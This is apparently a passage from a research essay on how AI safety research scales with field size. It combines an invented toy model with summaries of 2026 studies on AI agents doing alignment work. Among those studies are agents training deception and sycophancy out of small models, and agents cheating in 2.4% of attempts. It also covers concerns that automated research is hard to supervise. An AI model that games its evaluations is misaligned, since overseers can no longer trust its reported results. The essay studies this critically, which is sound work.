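The following model describes a field that benefits from growth at first and suffers from it later. Its numbers are invented and don't come from any data. If a researcher alone produces about one unit of work a year, let output per head in a field of N people be

p(N) = 1 + N/(N + 100) − 0.0005N

The second term is what each researcher gains from the others through advice, specialists and shared tools. It reaches 0.5 when the field has 100 members and never exceeds 1. The third term is the loss from crowding and duplicated work, which grows by the same amount with each new member. The field's total output is p times N.

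| Size of field | Output per head | Total output | Contribution of the next researcher | β at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.31 | 65 | 1.51 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1.45 | 145 | 1.65 | 1.14 |
| 300 | 1.60 | 480 | 1.64 | 1.02 |
| 600 | 1.56 | 934 | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 1,409 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 1,905 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.47 | 1,403 | −1.00 | −2.14 |

Output per researcher peaks when the field has about 350 people, each producing 1.6 units. Total output keeps rising until the field has about 2,000 people, when each produces only 0.95 units, slightly less than one person working alone. Between these two sizes, each newcomer lowers the average output but still adds to the total.

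The best field size for a funder is probably somewhere in between, because researchers cost money. If the funder is willing to pay a year's salary for one unit of work, the best size is about 990 people. Growing the field to 2,000 would roughly double the wage bill but increase output by only about a third.

If the loss from crowding is half as large (0.00025N), all these sizes increase.

| | Original crowding | Half the crowding |
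|---|---|---|
| Size with the highest output per head | about 350 | about 530 |
| Output per head at that size | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| Size at which a newcomer adds one unit | about 990 | about 2,000 |
| Size with the highest total output | about 2,000 | about 4,000 |
| Output per head at that size | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Halving the crowding doubles the field size at which total output peaks, but raises the size at which output per researcher peaks by only about 50%, because researchers in a field of that size already get most of the benefit of having colleagues. More grants or better sorting of papers could therefore raise the size a field can usefully reach much more than the size at which its members are most productive.

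The model also suggests that we might learn little from watching a field double. When it grows from 300 people to 600, output per head falls by about 3% with the original crowding and rises by about 2% with half as much. Total output therefore scales with field size to the power of 0.96 or 1.03, and luck in recruiting could produce a larger difference than that. Someone who measured either exponent might conclude that researchers hardly affect one another, but in the model each gains a great deal from colleagues, and crowding roughly offsets any further gain as the field grows.

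The straight-line crowding term is the least realistic part. It makes output per researcher negative in fields of more than about 3,950 people, and many real fields are larger than that. People in a large field would form subfields, start new journals and stop reading most of the papers, so the loss per person should level off.

### What an estimate for AI safety would need

No one seems to have published an estimate of β for AI safety, or of the field sizes at which output per researcher and total output would peak. Existing headcounts aren't enough to estimate these, because small changes in who counts as a researcher can switch the estimated network effect from negative to positive.

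Estimating output per researcher would require yearly counts of researchers, using a consistent definition, and a measure of the useful work those researchers did. Counting papers, with credit divided among co-authors, would be a start, but it would miss software, advice and research that companies keep private. Experienced researchers could also rate a random sample of each year's work, though they would need to wait a few years before rating it, and some would recognise whose work it was.

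Tracking individual researchers would also help, because beginners can lower average output even while everyone else gets more done. The records would need to include each person's experience, funding, computing power and use of AI tools, since any of these could raise output without help from colleagues.

The cause of growth matters most when estimating the effect of size, because promising topics attract people. A funder could separate the two by choosing at random which topics to expand. If the funder doubled ten of 20 similarly sized topics, and output per head in each topic would otherwise vary by about 30% for unrelated reasons, the estimate of β would have a standard error of about 0.19. The experiment would detect a β of 0.5, but probably not one of 0.8 or 1.2. It would also miss any benefit that the enlarged topics brought to the other ten.

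## When the added researchers are AI systems

In every model so far, the added researchers have been people. In 2026, some AI safety research is done by agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing code, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. Anyone who can pay for the computing power can start a thousand agents in an afternoon, whereas McAleese's count of technical researchers took three years to rise by 300.

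AI agents make headcount a worse measure of research effort. Suppose the number of researchers doubles while agents raise everyone's output by half. Total output triples, and someone who counts only people will calculate a β of about 1.6, even if no researcher gained anything from the others. Counting each agent as a person causes the opposite error. If 600 people ran ten agents each, the field would count as 6,600 researchers, and output per head would appear to fall sharply even if each person got more done.

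### What it takes to add an agent

A new human researcher takes up a mentor's time for months, but an AI agent can start work after reading a briefing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each agent read a survey of earlier research that four other agents had compiled, then proposed its first method.

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The $4 covers only the language model, not the chips that run the experiments. In an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an agent cost about $22 an hour including computing power. At that rate, running an agent all year costs about $190,000. A human researcher might cost $200,000 a year and work less than a quarter as many hours. The value of an hour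 of an agent's work depends heavily on the task.

Agents also share what they learn more easily than people do. An agent can upload a new method's code for the others to run and modify, while a person who hears about a colleague's new method has to understand it and often rebuild it.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train it out of a small model. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received the model's scores on several benchmarks. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum, and a leaderboard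 ranked the methods.

Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed. The AI agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. Their methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human proposal on all seven.

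Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people, because the people couldn't revise their methods after seeing their scores. The agents also tried about 150 methods for each behaviour, and because the scores are noisy, the highest is partly luck. Anthropic's most striking comparison is between the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the deception gap, and the average human proposal, which closed 20%. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

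### Do agents benefit from other agents?

When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from the search for a way to reduce sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each version only once, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than that drop, so the result is only suggestive.

Other experiments also found that agents waste effort when they work separately. In *AutoScientists* (2026), five of six agents that couldn't see one another's work made the same first improvement, and about a third of the budget went to duplicate experiments. In *AIRA_2* (2026), agents running in parallel on eight chips without sharing anything reached the same final performance as an agent with one chip.

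*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 25 puzzle games whose rules they had to work out by playing, and varied both the number of agents and whether they communicated.

| Agents | Games solved, working separately | Games solved, sharing findings | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
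| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

When the team grew from three agents to five, its success rate rose slightly faster than its size, giving a β of about 1.08. The team succeeded in 23 of 500 attempts with three agents and 40 of 500 with five, which is too few successes to distinguish a small positive network effect from a β of 1. All 40 successes came from four of the games.

Sharing also has drawbacks. The teams used nearly twice as much computing as the same number of separate agents, and separate agents did better when computing was scarce. Two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones on programming tasks where the agents could not reliably tell whether they were making progress.

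Much larger teams can perform worse than smaller ones. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 agents working separately, in ten teams of ten, and as one team. Every task was scored automatically, and only the best result counted. The ten small teams beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat the single large team on all four tasks that tested one. Growing that large team from 64 agents to 100 lowered its score on all four.

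The reason small teams do well is that cooperation raises the average result, while having several teams gives more chances of an unusually good one. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σa_N

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and a_N is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for 100. The table applies this to one of the machine-learning tasks, which has a maximum score of 100.

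| How the 100 agents work | Average score (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 82 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 92 |

One team of 100 agents gets only one attempt, so its expected result is the average for teams of that size, which isn't always higher than the average for smaller teams. Wang and colleagues also found that putting one agent in charge of assigning work made the teams perform worse.

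Other results are mixed. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), sharing helped four agents running GPT-6 Astra on all four programming tasks, but made weaker GPT-5.6 Luna agents worse on two of the three tasks they could do. Sharing combined with specialised roles gave the best result every time. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four agents beat one on three of four tasks, but progress levelled off when agents communicated. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that when the total computing budget is fixed, each agent's share can become too small once there are three or four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists earlier studies in which gains levelled off or reversed as the number of agents grew.

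### Copies make the same mistakes

Agents that are copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same published technique.

Chen and colleagues tried to create more variety by giving each of five agents a different human idea to start from. They sorted the agents' methods for preventing disguised harmful requests into eight families and calculated the effective number of families in use, which is higher when agents use the families more evenly. Teams with five ideas started at about 3.7, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the second half of the search, all the teams effectively used about 1.3 families, and the human ideas hadn't improved their results.

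Wen and colleagues had more success with variety. They gave nine agents a different problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Agents given different starting directions kept exploring different approaches and got better results than agents that weren't. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results differed. Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of an agent team's ideas and the team's performance, so narrowing isn't always harmful.

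Shared blind spots are probably more harmful when agents check research. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of serious errors. If three reviewers make independent mistakes, all three miss less than 1% of them. But if the reviewers are copies with a blind spot that covers 10% of serious errors, all three miss about 10%, and adding a hundred more copies would hardly lower that share.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found this kind of overlap in reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. However, most of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers made were correct, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel can be useful.

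### Questions without an automatic score

In most of these experiments, agents had a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and separate computing power for experiments.

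The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature and wrote complete papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' two papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents mostly lacked judgement. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.

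A test with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Newer models may also do better.

Running more agents would help less here than in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because no program can pick out the best paper. If one paper in 50 is good and an expert needs a day to judge each, finding a good one takes about ten working weeks, which may not be much quicker than doing the research. Kostakos (2026) makes a similar point in *Ignore the Writing* about journals and conferences, where one author can now produce plausible papers much faster than reviewers can read them.

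### When developers' output doubled

Software companies already have some experience of this problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer wanted to double their output with AI. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. In their main estimate, they attribute an increase of about 46% to AI use, though developers chose when and how much to use it.

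The total number of pull requests roughly tripled because there were also more developers, but the number of reviewers rose by only half.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer (before = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests no human had reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. People were evidently already doing as much careful reviewing as they could or would.

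The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so the lighter review did no obvious harm. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses some defects and any damage that makes the code harder to maintain. Lighter review may be riskier in research, because faulty software often fails visibly, while a wrong conclusion that a model is safe may go unnoticed until someone relies on it.

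### Fewer people, or more experienced ones?

On one view, AI agents make a large human community less necessary, because each researcher can get more done without waiting for a colleague with the right skills, and agents don't compete for jobs or need mentors. Wen and colleagues argue that handing well-defined problems to agents would free people for vaguer and riskier ones. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that agents could also do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI research.

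The other view is that when agents do research, progress is limited by judging the work rather than doing it, so the field needs more people with good judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. It argues that this could happen even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, because important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise.

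Chen and colleagues' results support both views. Starting from an experienced researcher's idea didn't improve the agents' performance, which suggests that they can find methods without much guidance. But the choice of benchmarks mattered a lot. When agents used just one benchmark to develop a defense against malicious instructions hidden in a model's data, they closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Someone has to notice when a benchmark is too narrow, and also catch cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 2.4% of about 1,600 attempts. Wen and colleagues likewise expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck. When they tried one of their agents' best ideas on a much larger model, it gave no clear improvement.

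Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week carrying out a project and 10 hours choosing and checking it. If agents take over the 30 hours, the researcher can oversee four projects instead of one.

| Share of agents' projects worth using | Useful projects a week, 10 hours of oversight each | Useful projects a week, 20 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.5 |

The first view is right for work near the top left of the table, where agents rarely fail and people can check their work quickly. Training a model to do better on several good benchmarks may already belong there. The two projects that Kirgis and colleagues tested would fall below the bottom row, because the agents completed both but the experts accepted neither.

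This also changes which newcomers make their colleagues more productive. Someone who can only run routine experiments adds less when agents can run them for a few dollars an hour, while someone who can spot a misleading result may save many people from relying on it. The employers MATS interviewed similarly expected Connectors to become more valuable. But people often learn to judge experiments by running them. If organisations stop hiring beginners because agents are cheaper, a few years later they may have too few experienced people to check the agents' work.
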